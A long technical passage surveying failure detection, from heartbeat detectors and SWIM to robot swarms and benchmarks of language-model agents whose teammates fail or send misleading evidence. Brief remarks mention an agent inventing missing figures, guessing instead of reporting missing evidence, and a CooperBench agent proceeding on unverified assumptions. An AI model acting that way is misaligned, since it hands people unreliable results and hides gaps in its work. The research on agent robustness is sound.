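In a replay of recorded heartbeats, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 greatly reduced false suspicions because most late heartbeats then arrived in time. False suspicions dropped sharply again between thresholds of 8 and 12, where the loss of a single heartbeat no longer triggered suspicion. The average time to detect a crash rose sharply above a threshold of about 10. The detector performed about as well as an earlier adaptive one by Chen and colleagues, so its main benefit is flexibility.

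The second drop also shows that φ should not be taken literally. If gaps followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 8 would produce one false suspicion per hundred million heartbeats, but lost heartbeats were far more common than that. Software still uses the method. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for building distributed applications, has a *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* that fits a normal distribution to past heartbeat intervals.

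### Pings and second opinions

If every agent in a group sends heartbeats to every other, the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size. SWIM, a protocol that Das, Gupta and Motivala, in *SWIM*, presented in 2002, avoids this by having the members check on one another at random. In each period, every member does the following:

1. It picks another member and sends it a ping.
2. If no reply arrives within a short time, it asks *k* other members to ping the target and pass on any reply.
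3. If there is still no reply by the end of the period, it marks the target as suspect and tells the group, by attaching the news to its ordinary pings and replies.
4. If the suspect responds before a second, longer timeout runs out, the group clears it. Otherwise the group drops it.

The indirect pings help distinguish a dead member from a bad connection between two live ones, but they don't rule out false suspicions. If the network loses 10% of messages at random, a ping and its reply both arrive 81% of the time. An indirect ping takes four messages, which all arrive 66% of the time. A check on a healthy member therefore fails completely in about 6.5% of cases with one helper (0.19 × 0.34) and 0.8% with three.

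Detection time barely depends on the size of the group. In a large group, the chance that at least one member pings a particular other member in a given period is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, so the expected wait until the first ping is *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.6 periods. Das and colleagues measured average times close to this in a cluster of PCs. They used a two-second period, which makes the expected time until the first suspicion a little over three seconds. Purely random choices could leave a crashed member unpinged for a long time, so each member goes through its whole list in random order before it pings anyone twice.

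The suspicion stage adds delay, but it can keep many more healthy processes in the group. Das and colleagues had 17 processes join a group one after another while they discarded 10% of messages, with one helper per check. By the calculation above, a full group of that size would produce about one false alarm per period. Without the suspicion stage, the group shrank to two members in one version of the protocol and four in another. With it, the group settled at twelve, still missing five healthy processes.

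### A detector that doubts itself

A slow failure detector can report healthy machines as failed because it processes their replies too late. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, describe this happening to users of their SWIM software when a machine was overloaded. In a test with 100 machines, overloading one was enough to cause false reports.

Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 members and repeatedly froze message handling at up to 32 of them. Across all runs, ordinary SWIM, including its suspicion stage, produced 339,002 false reports that an unfrozen member had failed. Only 1,326 of these came from other unfrozen members, and the rest came from members the experimenters had frozen.

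In one solution, each member keeps a score of its own health. The score gets worse when the member's pings go unanswered or it has to refute a suspicion about itself, and improves with each successful ping. A member with a bad score waits longer before it suspects anyone. Members also start with a long suspicion timeout and shorten it as others independently report the same suspicion.

| | Ordinary SWIM | With Lifeguard |
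|---|---|---|
| False reports, all members | 339,002 | 5,193 |
| False reports from unfrozen members | 1,326 | 25 |
| Median time to first detection | 12.4 s | 12.5 s |
| 99th percentile of time to first detection | 17.0 s | 17.9 s |

Most of the 12.4 seconds is the suspicion timeout, which is about 10.5 seconds for a group of 128. With more aggressive settings, Dadgar and colleagues cut the median detection time by around 45% and still had 68% fewer false reports from unfrozen members than ordinary SWIM.

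The same reasoning applies to the market report. If A, B, C and D all seem to go silent at once, the coordinator should check its own connection and its backlog of unread messages before it suspects four separate crashes.

### Signs of life and signs of progress

A heartbeat shows that the program sending it is running, but that program may not be the part of the agent that does the work. A language-model agent usually consists of a model and a host program that calls it, runs its tools and handles its messages. If the host sends heartbeats from a separate thread, they continue while a database query hangs or the model repeats the same search for an hour.

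Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop, so that the heartbeats stop if the loop is blocked. But a loop that waits three minutes for a response from the model may send no heartbeats during the wait and look dead.

The draft therefore adds a progress counter to each heartbeat, which the agent increases after every completed step, such as a model call or a tool call. If the counter doesn't change for too long during a task, a status server marks the agent as "stalled". Each agent sets this limit when it registers, since generating a 3D model takes longer than writing a paragraph. Tasks that are waiting for human approval or another agent's input don't count as stalled.

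This catches a hung query but not a repeated search, because each search is a completed step and increases the counter. The draft also allows a maximum duration for each task, which would eventually catch the loop but brings back the problem of choosing a timeout. A counter tied to the result would be more informative. If C has to find forty prices and reports how many it has found, the coordinator can see that the number has been stuck at twelve since 9:10, though not whether those twelve prices are right.

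### Gray failure

An agent can pass every health check while doing no useful work for the agents that depend on it. Huang, Guo and colleagues, in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (2018), call such partial, hard-to-detect failures gray failures. One of their examples involves ZooKeeper, a service that programs use for coordination. After a brief network problem, a software defect almost froze an entire ZooKeeper cluster, and clients could no longer write data. The cluster's leader kept exchanging heartbeats with its followers, so the heartbeat detector reported no fault.

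Other programs had plenty of evidence of the failure. A database that relied on ZooKeeper ran into many timeouts, and its unserved requests piled up. Followers that asked the leader for a copy of its data got errors. But programmers usually write code that handles such errors, for example by retrying or using an old result, without reporting them to anyone else. In the market report, B might ask C for a price, get no answer, use an estimate and never mention it to the coordinator.

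Huang and colleagues built Panorama, a system that turns these errors into reports. A tool inserts reporting code wherever one component calls another, and the components share their observations. To judge a component, Panorama groups the reports by observer and by the operation it attempted, then considers several recent reports, so one successful request doesn't hide a series of failures. The researchers reproduced 15 gray failures from real systems, and Panorama detected each in less than 7 seconds. The existing detectors they tested caught only one, after 86 seconds. Panorama slowed the monitored systems by less than 3%.

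Evidence from dependents can mislead too. Huang and colleagues point out that if a buffer sits between two components, a request can appear to succeed even though the component behind the buffer has failed. A coordinator that assigns work through a message queue has the same problem, because the queue can accept an assignment for C even if C has failed.

Gosmar and colleagues' draft includes a simple version of this remedy. When an agent's call to another agent times out, the caller should report the timeout to the status server, which displays it next to the other agent's report on its own health. The caller's report doesn't override the other agent's, because the problem may be the caller's.

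For language-model agents, a gray failure can also be wrong output that goes undetected. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that classical detectors miss this because they assume an agent is either healthy or crashed. In *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), other agents review each answer. A detector compares an agent's recent scores with those of its neighbors on the same kind of task, and isolates the agent if its scores stay well below theirs.

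The main tests simulated failure by secretly replacing the model behind two of six agents with a much weaker one. When the second agent failed later than the first, the team needed an average of 8.0 tasks to isolate the first and 12.4 to isolate the second. These averages come from five runs with severe degradation, and a milder decline could take longer to detect. In a separate check, reviewers gave healthy agents' answers an average score of 0.89 out of 1 and degraded agents' answers 0.08.

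On one pair of strong and weak models, a detector with a fixed score threshold found both degraded agents but also isolated all four healthy ones, while the detector that compared agents with their neighbors isolated no healthy agents. However, the reviews use many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Chen and colleagues report about 51,000 per task during degradation, compared with 15,000 for a centrally managed team without such reviews. The reviewed team answered 84% of tasks correctly and the centrally managed team 42%, but the experimenters had made one of the two degraded agents the manager.

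## Robot swarms: how one stopped robot can hold back the rest

Gray failures also occur in swarms of physical robots. A swarm is a group of simple, mostly identical robots with no fixed leader. Each robot acts only on what it can sense nearby and on messages from its neighbors. A robot whose wheels have stopped may keep signaling to its neighbors as usual, and in some swarms this slows down the whole group.

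### Why engineers expected swarms to tolerate failure

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2006) lists several reasons a swarm might be robust. It has no central part whose loss would stop everything. Each robot is simple, so less in it can break. There are also many robots, so the others can carry on when one fails.

The simplest argument that swarms are reliable assumes that each of *N* robots fails independently with probability *p*, and that the swarm fails only if all of them do, which has probability *p*^*N*. Ten robots that each fail on 10% of missions would all fail on one mission in ten billion. Winfield and Nembrini reject this calculation because one surviving robot usually can't do a swarm's job.

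Winfield and Nembrini then analyzed qualitatively how six faults in a small number of robots would affect a swarm that has to find and surround a target, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. They considered each fault's effect on five group behaviors, such as staying together and moving toward the target. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six were serious. In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer travel but remained part of the group. A total failure, such as a dead battery, was the least serious fault. Despite the serious cases, they concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust.

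### How a stopped robot anchors the others

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the effect on ten e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled research robots. The swarm had to travel to an infrared beacon. Each robot followed three rules:

1. If another robot or an obstacle is too close, move away from it.
2. If 2.5 seconds pass without such a maneuver, turn toward the apparent center of the nearby robots, judging by their flashing infrared signals.
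3. If the beacon is in view, keep slightly more distance from other robots.

The group drifts toward the beacon even though no single robot can tell which direction it is in. The robots at the front can see the beacon and block it from those behind, and the resulting difference in spacing moves the group toward it. This takes at least five robots.

When only a robot's motors fail, it keeps sending its infrared signal, so its neighbors still include it when they estimate the center of the group. They drift toward the beacon, but the stopped robot shifts the estimated center backward, and rule 2 keeps turning them toward it. Robots farther away stay close to those neighbors, so they are held back too. The group moves away only if the drift of the working robots overcomes this pull, and some working robots may stay behind, circling the stopped one.

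A robot with a dead battery sends no signal. The others drive around it as they would around any obstacle.

Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to get clear of the failed robots, in ten runs of each case. They compared this with the time the swarm would have taken if no failed robot had slowed it down.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
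| One robot dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 s | Not given |

A dead robot delayed the swarm by about one minute, well within the variation between runs. A robot with failed motors delayed it by about nine minutes. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs, so the mean of 1,279 seconds understates the damage. In the other six runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

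A single run can make a swarm seem much more fault-tolerant. In a blog post about one trial, Winfield (2008) described how eight working robots eventually pulled free of two with failed motors, and took this as evidence of a very high level of fault tolerance.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield then asked whether adding robots would help. Their model treats a swarm of *N* robots as working if at least *k* of them work. If each robot is still working after time *t* with probability *p* = e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the mean time before a robot fails, the reliability of the swarm is

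R = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *N*.

They set *M* to eight hours, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. With *N* = 10 and *k* = 5, reliability starts to drop quickly after about 100 minutes. In this version, adding robots always increases reliability, because five working robots are enough, whatever the swarm's size.

But the swarm also needs time to get away from each stopped robot, and a larger swarm needs longer. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind. Its diameter is proportional to √*N* and its speed is proportional to 1/√*N*, so the escape time is proportional to *N*. Since ten robots took 879 seconds, Bjerknes and Winfield used 87.9 seconds per robot.

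They also raised *k* to 90% of *N*, because the swarm always recovered from one motor failure in ten robots but often did not recover from two. The swarm now fails if more than a tenth of its robots break down during a single escape. The number of failures it can tolerate grows in proportion to *N*, but the expected number grows roughly with *N*², because there are more robots to fail and each escape takes longer. Putting these values into the formula gives the following results.

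| Robots | Escape time | Failures tolerated | Failures expected during escape | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 117 min | 8 | 17.3 | Below 0.01 |

With more reliable robots, the problem appears only in larger swarms. If the robots' mean time before failure rises from 8 to 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from about 20 robots to about 70.

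The model makes the strong assumptions that robots fail independently and at a constant rate, that the swarm stays circular, and that nobody repairs or removes a failed robot. The 10% limit and the escape time come from swarms of ten, and Bjerknes and Winfield admit that the limit may not hold for larger ones. The failure rate comes from other kinds of robots.

Most importantly, the model treats every failure as a motor failure. When robots fail completely, the measured escape time is 387 seconds for ten robots, and the swarm can tolerate losing at least two in ten. With those values, the same formula gives a swarm of 40 a reliability above 0.999. The decline in reliability as swarms grow therefore comes almost entirely from robots that stop moving but keep signaling.

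Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) provide some independent support for the effect of size. In *Bugs with Features*, they simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots with different movement rules. For a given percentage of stuck robots, the larger swarms seemed to lose their common direction more easily.

### Three ways to notice a failed robot

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need robots that can detect failed neighbors and respond to them. One option is for robots to flash lights as a heartbeat signal. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) had each robot adjust the timing of its flashes to match its neighbors, as some fireflies do, until they flashed in synchrony. The robots then treated a missing flash as a sign of a fault. In tests with real robots and in simulation, they detected failed robots correctly and promptly. A swarm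 with simulated self-repair also survived fairly high failure rates.

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) point out in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* that these tests covered only complete failures. A robot with broken motors can still flash, so this method may miss the very robots that hold a swarm back. *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* describes a partial remedy, in which a robot that detects its own fault deliberately stops flashing. If a faulty e-puck switched off its infrared signal, it would also stop pulling on its neighbors. Like Schneider's fail-stop processor, a robot that stops signaling when it detects a fault turns a harmful failure into one that others can detect.

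Tarapore and colleagues instead had robots judge their neighbors' behavior. In their simulations of 20 robots, each robot described every neighbor in range with six yes-or-no features. Two concerned the neighbor's surroundings, two its movements and two its reactions to events. One feature recorded whether the neighbor had another robot within 15 centimeters for most of the past ten seconds.

The robots exchanged these descriptions and settled disagreements by majority vote. Each then ran a classifier, modeled on interactions between immune cells, that learned during operation which combinations of features were normal. Finally, the robots voted on their verdicts, and each accepted the group's verdict on a neighbor after receiving more than five votes on that neighbor.

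Tarapore and colleagues report timely detection and a low rate of false positives, and the designer can make detection faster by accepting more false positives, or slower to get fewer. The method doesn't need a description of correct behavior in advance, so it can keep working when the swarm's normal behavior changes. But a detector that learns what is normal from the group could miss a fault that most of the group shares.

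Shefi and colleagues wanted robots to detect stuck neighbors by sight alone, without exchanging messages. This is difficult because the observing robot's camera is also moving, so a stuck robot seems to drift past, while a healthy one traveling alongside seems to stand still. The observer could correct for its own motion if it had an exact measure of that motion, but it may not, because its wheels can slip or another robot can push it.

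Their solution is modeled on young locusts, which alternate between walking and standing still. Each simulated robot moved for one to two seconds, then paused for about 0.6 seconds and marked any neighbor that appeared motionless as faulty. Healthy robots also pause, so two that pause at the same time may each mark the other as faulty.

With these settings, each robot in a fault-free swarm of 40 wrongly marked an average of 1.7 neighbors per cycle. Across all the settings Shefi and colleagues tried, the figure was about one to two, or 10–20% of a robot's neighbors. When the robots consistently avoided every neighbor they had marked, the swarm split into groups that went in different directions.

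The researchers therefore had each robot choose at random at every step, with equal odds, whether to avoid a neighbor it had marked as faulty or treat it as healthy. With eight of the 40 robots stuck, the swarm kept a common direction almost as well as one with perfect fault detection. This method made a healthy swarm slower, but the swarm's speed held up as more robots got stuck, while the speed of the ordinary swarm fell sharply.

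Fewer false suspicions did not always lead to better movement. When the robots moved for 2 to 3.5 seconds between pauses, false suspicions fell from 1.7 to 1.1 per cycle, but heading agreement, which is 1 when all the robots point the same way, fell from 0.85 to 0.78. Shefi and colleagues do not yet have a theory for choosing these intervals.

### Withdrawing before a failure

Many robots wear out gradually, so they may be able to leave before they get in the way. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated robots that collected resources for 15 minutes while their motors and sensors got steadily worse. Under one policy, a robot drove back to base for repair or replacement as soon as the swarm detected a fault. Under the other, it shut down on the spot, and a replacement set out from the base.

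With a perfect detector, robots usually did best if they headed home when their worst component had fallen to between 60% and 80% of full health. Robots that left later had already been working slowly and found it harder to get home. Those that left earlier interrupted their work too often.

O'Keeffe then used a realistic detector, which compares the robots' behavior. In ten of the eleven setups with a reported comparison, the swarm collected between 64% and 950% more when robots returned than when they shut down. This comparison favors returning because the detector usually raised the alarm while a robot could still do useful work, and shutting it down lost that work. O'Keeffe also compared returning robots, still with the realistic detector, to robots shut down at the best moment using a perfect detector. In the same ten setups, the returning robots collected between 16% less and 50% more.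 Returning therefore roughly matched the best possible shutdown policy and also saved the robots.

Shutting down did so badly partly because the stopped robots became obstacles. Working robots spent more time near them while driving around them, so some also broke down there and made the obstacle larger. In one environment, stopped robots could completely block the two-meter-wide corridors between the base and the resources.

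Returning to base did worse than shutting down in one setup, where five robots had no global positioning and had to maintain a chain of contact with the base. Five were too few to maintain the chain, and the robots often got stuck at the limits of their range. When one shut down, its replacement could work for a while within the network that the others still provided. O'Keeffe concludes that a robot needs to plan its return carefully when others depend on its position.

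Returning to base makes less sense if a fault comes and goes. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, simulated robots that keep a formation by passing position data down from a leader. Sometimes a robot passed on wrong positions, which is undetected wrong output, not silence. Each robot set up backup routes to the leader in advance and compared data from its usual source with data from the backups. If most of the backups indicated a fault, the robot switched to one of them until the fault passed.

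Rare faults were the hardest to detect. In tests with 20 robots, one faulty source and little noise, the method detected 27% of faults when they occurred 1% of the time, and about 75% when they occurred 35% of the time. The false-positive rate fell from 33% to about 10% over the same range.

In a simulation of 200 robots, an unprotected formation fell apart within 25 seconds under a 10% fault rate. A protected formation held almost perfectly until the rate rose to 35% for 20 seconds, and then it lost about half its robots. Oğuz and colleagues assume that the leader never fails and that at least one route is free of faults.

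A swarm can also replace a failed leader. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024), robots form a temporary hierarchy in which one acts as the "brain" and coordinates the rest. If the brain fails, the nearest robot automatically takes its place and continues with the same goals and planned structure. It can do this because every robot starts with a map of that structure and can act as a brain. Members of the group or new recruits can replace other failed robots. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the hierarchy with up to 12 real robots and 250 simulated ones.

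### What carries over to software agents

Anchoring can occur in software if healthy agents keep adjusting to a failed one while it appears to be alive. Suppose the four workers on the market report are peers, and nobody may publish while a teammate is still working. If C's program visibly crashes, the others can publish without the prices, but if C's model is stuck and its host keeps reporting "working", they all wait.

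The danger is smaller when the tasks are separate. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish teamwork, where the result depends on interaction, from parallel work, where any robot could finish the job alone and extra robots only make it faster. A coordinator that collects independent sections can lose one without delaying the others, as long as it doesn't wait for all of them before continuing.

The figures for swarm size don't apply to teams of AI programs, because they depend on how far a group of robots has to travel and how fast it moves, and programs don't travel. A crashed program also doesn't block a corridor, so the main drawback of shutting down on the spot in O'Keeffe's simulations largely disappears, though the program may still obstruct others in other ways, such as by leaving a file locked.

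Software agents also can't watch each other move, as neighboring robots can. The closest equivalent would be access to C's tool calls or the files it changes, which the surrounding software would have to provide. C's behavior is also harder to compare with its teammates' than in a swarm of identical robots, because only C works on prices. For the same reason, no teammate can replace C unless someone gives it access to the data.

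Withdrawal before failure seems easier to transfer to language-model agents. An agent's host can measure how full the agent's context window is and how much of its budget remains. C could hand over its notes while it still has room to write them, much as O'Keeffe's robots leave while they can still drive. This would not help with a sudden provider error, and the handover would need to include anything teammates still need from C.

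## How language-model agents react when a teammate does not answer

If worker C stops without handing over its notes, the coordinator's language model can ask C again, wait, look for the missing prices elsewhere, publish without them or invent figures. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen language models in a similar position and recorded what the models did.

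### A test in which every colleague matters

In the UnCoBench benchmark, the model under test plays the main agent, whose job resembles the coordinator's. It questions several other agents, each of which holds private records, to decide whether any of three candidates meets a list of conditions. If one does, it must also calculate a number from the records. An answer counts as correct only if both the decision and the number are right.

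In one task, a committee must choose the director of a mine. Among other requirements, candidates need at least 12 years of underground experience and must have passed a background check in March 2026. Only one candidate, Marcus Vance, qualifies. One colleague knows that Vance would get a relocation grant of 45,000 Australian dollars and another knows about an allowance of 15,000, so the correct answer is to appoint Vance at a total cost of 60,000 dollars.

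Each task has a reliable version, in which every colleague answers properly, and three versions in which one colleague fails:

- **Missed request.** The colleague overlooks the first request and sends nothing.
- **Incomplete evidence.** The reply is true but too vague. For example, it gives Vance's experience as between 5 and 30 years, when the record says 17.
- **Misaligned evidence.** The reply answers a slightly different question. For example, it reports that Vance failed a background check in April, although the task asks about March.

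The test would show little if the main agent could work out the answer without the failed colleague. To rule this out, a program hides one colleague's records, keeps everyone else's, and tries every value the hidden facts could take. The colleague is necessary only if these values allow more than one answer or make more than one candidate eligible. For example, without the background-check records, the main agent can't tell whether Vance passed in March, so the right decision could be to appoint Vance or to appoint nobody. The community relations colleague holds no record that affects the decision, so the designers never pick them to fail.

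A separate language model also had to solve each task three times, with all the records available but in a different order each time. Of 1,296 candidate tasks, 1,000 passed every check. Each had four versions, so every model received 4,000 tasks.

### Missed requests and misleading replies

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the thirteen models.

| Model | Reliable | Missed request | Incomplete evidence | Misaligned evidence |
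|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 97.4 | 77.0 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 14.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1 | 51.9 | 90.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 76.1 | 47.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 31.1 | 24.0 | 9.0 |

Scores fell by at most 3.3 percentage points for twelve of the thirteen models when a colleague missed the first request. Misaligned evidence lowered scores by between 6.0 and 78.8 points.

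A misaligned reply is harder to notice than a missing one because the agent still receives an answer, just as a faulty tool can return a wrong result without an error message. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost equally good at getting an answer from a silent teammate. But when the evidence was misaligned, Claude Opus 5 followed up in 90.8% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 46.6%.

Muse-Glimmer-30B is the exception, solving 99.1% of the reliable tasks but only 51.9% of those with a missed request, even though it took an average of 2.6 more rounds on the latter. A model that does well with responsive teammates may therefore do much worse when one doesn't answer.

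### The cost of getting an answer

In each round, the main agent takes one action, and it can question several colleagues at once or wait. Most models needed a little over two rounds when everyone was reliable. Repeating a missed question adds one round, which is about what Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 added on average (1.00 and 1.06).

GPT-5.6 Sol used 2.80 extra rounds and spent 1.46 of them waiting. Qwen3.8-27B spent 0.51 extra rounds waiting. After the missed request, GPT-5.6 Sol contacted the silent teammate more than once in 43% of tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 37%.

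Waiting did not help in this benchmark because the colleague had overlooked the request and needed a new one, but the main agent could not have known this. If the colleague had been working on a slow query, waiting would have been reasonable and a second request might have duplicated the work. The extra rounds therefore measure inefficiency in this setting, but not necessarily in others.

Five of the models also faced tasks in which two or three colleagues missed the first request. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

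| Model | One silent colleague | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.2 | 86.6 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 79.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.1 | 76.8 | 73.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 33.7 | 33.8 |

A main agent that asked again could still get all the evidence. GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma 4 31B scored highest when one colleague was silent, but their scores fell the most as the number of silent colleagues grew, so recovering from one missed request doesn't guarantee that a model can keep track of three.

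Huang, Zhang and colleagues then combined the faults, so that one teammate missed the request, another left out a value and a third sent misaligned evidence. Six models scored between 5.8% and 45.2%, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. If each fault had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as it did alone, these two models would have scored about 35% and 66%, so the combination was harder than the separate results suggested.

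### Would a hint have helped?

To find out where recovery broke down, the researchers gave six models hints after the failure, none of which revealed the answer. The vaguest hint indicated only that one earlier exchange needed attention. More specific hints identified the exchange, then described the problem, and finally told the main agent what to do about it.

Even without hints, five of the six models did nearly as well when colleagues missed requests as when colleagues were reliable, so hints could improve their results only a little. Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered most of its lost accuracy once a hint identified the unanswered request. It could apparently use the missing evidence but had trouble working out which request was still open.

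The most specific hints, which gave exact instructions, brought all six models close to their scores with reliable colleagues when evidence was incomplete. With misaligned evidence, the hints did so for only four models, while Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B still scored far lower than with reliable colleagues.

A general warning was much less useful. Adding "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the instructions of four models changed their accuracy by at most 2.2 points in the reliable version or any of the three versions with one fault. For the market report, this suggests that telling the coordinator "C has not delivered the prices" would help more than a standing reminder that workers sometimes fail.

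The software around the model can also track open requests. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for organizing groups of agents, gives a waiting agent a record of its original question, who should answer it and what is still missing. If the time limit passes, the question stays open and the missing result does not count as accepted. The responsible agent's supervisor can then ask for clarification, assign a replacement or drop the requirement if it is obsolete. Before a wait begins, the software checks that the other agent doesn't need the waiting agent's result first, since both could otherwise wait forever.

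### A colleague that always answers the second time

The biggest limit of UnCoBench's missed requests is that the silent colleague answers when the main agent asks again. This is a temporary omission, like the case in which C sits idle because its assignment never arrived, rather than a permanent crash. Because asking again always works eventually, the results do not show whether a model would stop asking when further requests were useless.

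UnCoBench's designers chose tasks in which the main agent cannot determine the answer without information from certain colleagues. If one of those colleagues crashed, the main agent should report which evidence is missing. UnCoBench includes no such crashes, and its scoring gives no credit for admitting that the answer is unknown. A model trained only on tasks like these might learn to keep asking a crashed colleague, or to guess.

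Agents can also go ahead without an answer they need. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work separately and then merge their code, describes an agent that needed a decision from its partner and did not get one. Both agents kept working, on assumptions that might not have been compatible. In the market report, the same thing would happen if B chose one currency for its price comparisons while C, which never answered B's question about which currency to use, chose another.

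### A failed model whose error notice everyone received

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) examines groups with a member that never came back. The study covers 208 runs, most of them group conversations about a fictional project, such as building a food delivery app in three months for €50,000. Each agent's instructions usually contained only its own name and a list of the other members, with no roles.

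The baseline group included seven different language models that took part and an eighth, a version of DeepSeek R1, that the hosting company had withdrawn. Every attempt to call the eighth model returned an error notice, which the software broadcast to the whole group. The failure was permanent but not silent, so the other agents did not have to infer it from missing messages.

El Kandoussi distinguished three levels of response and counted 13 responses in the 21 baseline runs:

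| Level | What another agent did | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noted that the model was absent | 8 |
| 2 | Took over some of its work | 2 |
| 3 | Redistributed its tasks | 3 |

All 13 came from six runs. In the other 15 runs, no agent responded to the failure in a way that met these definitions, although the notice had gone to everyone.

Two language models classified every message, and a label counted only if they agreed. A human who checked a sample found that the models had sometimes mistaken messages to the whole group for responses to the failure, so El Kandoussi filtered those messages out.

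Responses rose from about 0.6 per run in the baseline to 2.4 when the agents saw one another's real model names, and to 3.5 when El Kandoussi shuffled the order in which they spoke. There were none when the agents had empty instructions and therefore no list of members. It is unclear why speaking order matters so much, but the difference suggests that spontaneous compensation depends on details a designer could easily overlook.

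Some responses also did little about the lost member. In one example from another condition, an agent thanked a teammate for "the heads up about the model decommissioning" and promised to check the recommended alternatives, but didn't ask whether the missing model had left any work unfinished.

El Kandoussi concludes that groups have "a degree of built-in fault tolerance". The baseline is weak evidence for this, since only five responses in 21 runs involved taking over or redistributing work. The study also did not measure task performance, so it can't show whether those responses improved the plans or ignoring the failure harmed them. But the agents may have had less reason to react than a coordinator whose only source of prices has disappeared, because they had no assigned roles and the withdrawn model had never contributed anything.

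### When a language-model teammate never returns

Few published experiments permanently remove a language-model agent mid-task and measure the result. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) did this in *MA-Mesh*. They stopped each agent with 30% probability and made sure that every run lost at least one. A stopped agent sent nothing more, but the agents after it could continue.

The table shows the percentage of successful runs in one of their benchmarks, where teams had to write programs with graphical interfaces from long specifications. MetaGPT, EvoMAC and C+I are existing designs for teams of language-model agents.

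| Team | No induced failures | Agents stopped |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 |
| EvoMAC | 72.8 | 48.0 |
| C+I | 68.1 | 4.5 |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 71.1 |

C+I includes agents that challenge and inspect the others' work. It succeeded in 47.4% of runs when the researchers corrupted some agents' outputs, but in only 4.5% when they stopped agents. This may be because reviewers can sometimes repair a damaged message but have nothing to correct when a message is missing.

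MA-Mesh attaches a small program, called a proxy, to each agent and routes all messages through the proxies. If an agent exceeds its time limit, its proxy calls a separate meta-agent, which creates a replacement with a refined description of the same role. The replacement then receives the original request. Adding MA-Mesh to MetaGPT raised its success rate from 7.4% to 66.9% in tests where agents were stopped.

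Lee and colleagues report that MA-Mesh detected every stopped agent. In Chandra and Toueg's terms, this result measures completeness but not accuracy, because it doesn't count healthy agents that the system replaced by mistake. The design also relies on the proxies and the meta-agent to keep working.

The experiment gives less evidence about how language models choose to react, because in MA-Mesh a timer triggers the replacement and no teammate has to decide that C is gone. The unprotected teams followed workflows with no way to replace a lost member, so their low scores don't show what the same models would do if they had one. The main tests also used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025 that is much less capable than current ones. Zhou and colleagues disrupted communication at different stages and found that the damage from missing messages also varies with the workflow.

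Agents can compensate for a slow teammate without a mechanism for replacing it if they can choose their own tasks. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming subtasks. Some teams had a fixed task list for each agent, while in others the agents claimed tasks themselves, so a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one had not reached. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds when agents claimed their own tasks and 2.64 seconds when they had fixed lists.

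Members of the self-organizing teams sometimes overwrote one another's files, and these teams had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for teams with fixed lists. The median self-organizing team was also slower than a single agent, while the median team with fixed lists was 1.36 times as fast as one. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave crashes and unresponsive agents to future work, so it's unclear whether the benefit of flexibility would outweigh these drawbacks if a member disappeared completely.

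### Agents that learn to compensate

There is more work on lost teammates in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. A drone that failed was gone for the rest of the mission, and the others had to visit the sensors it had not reached.

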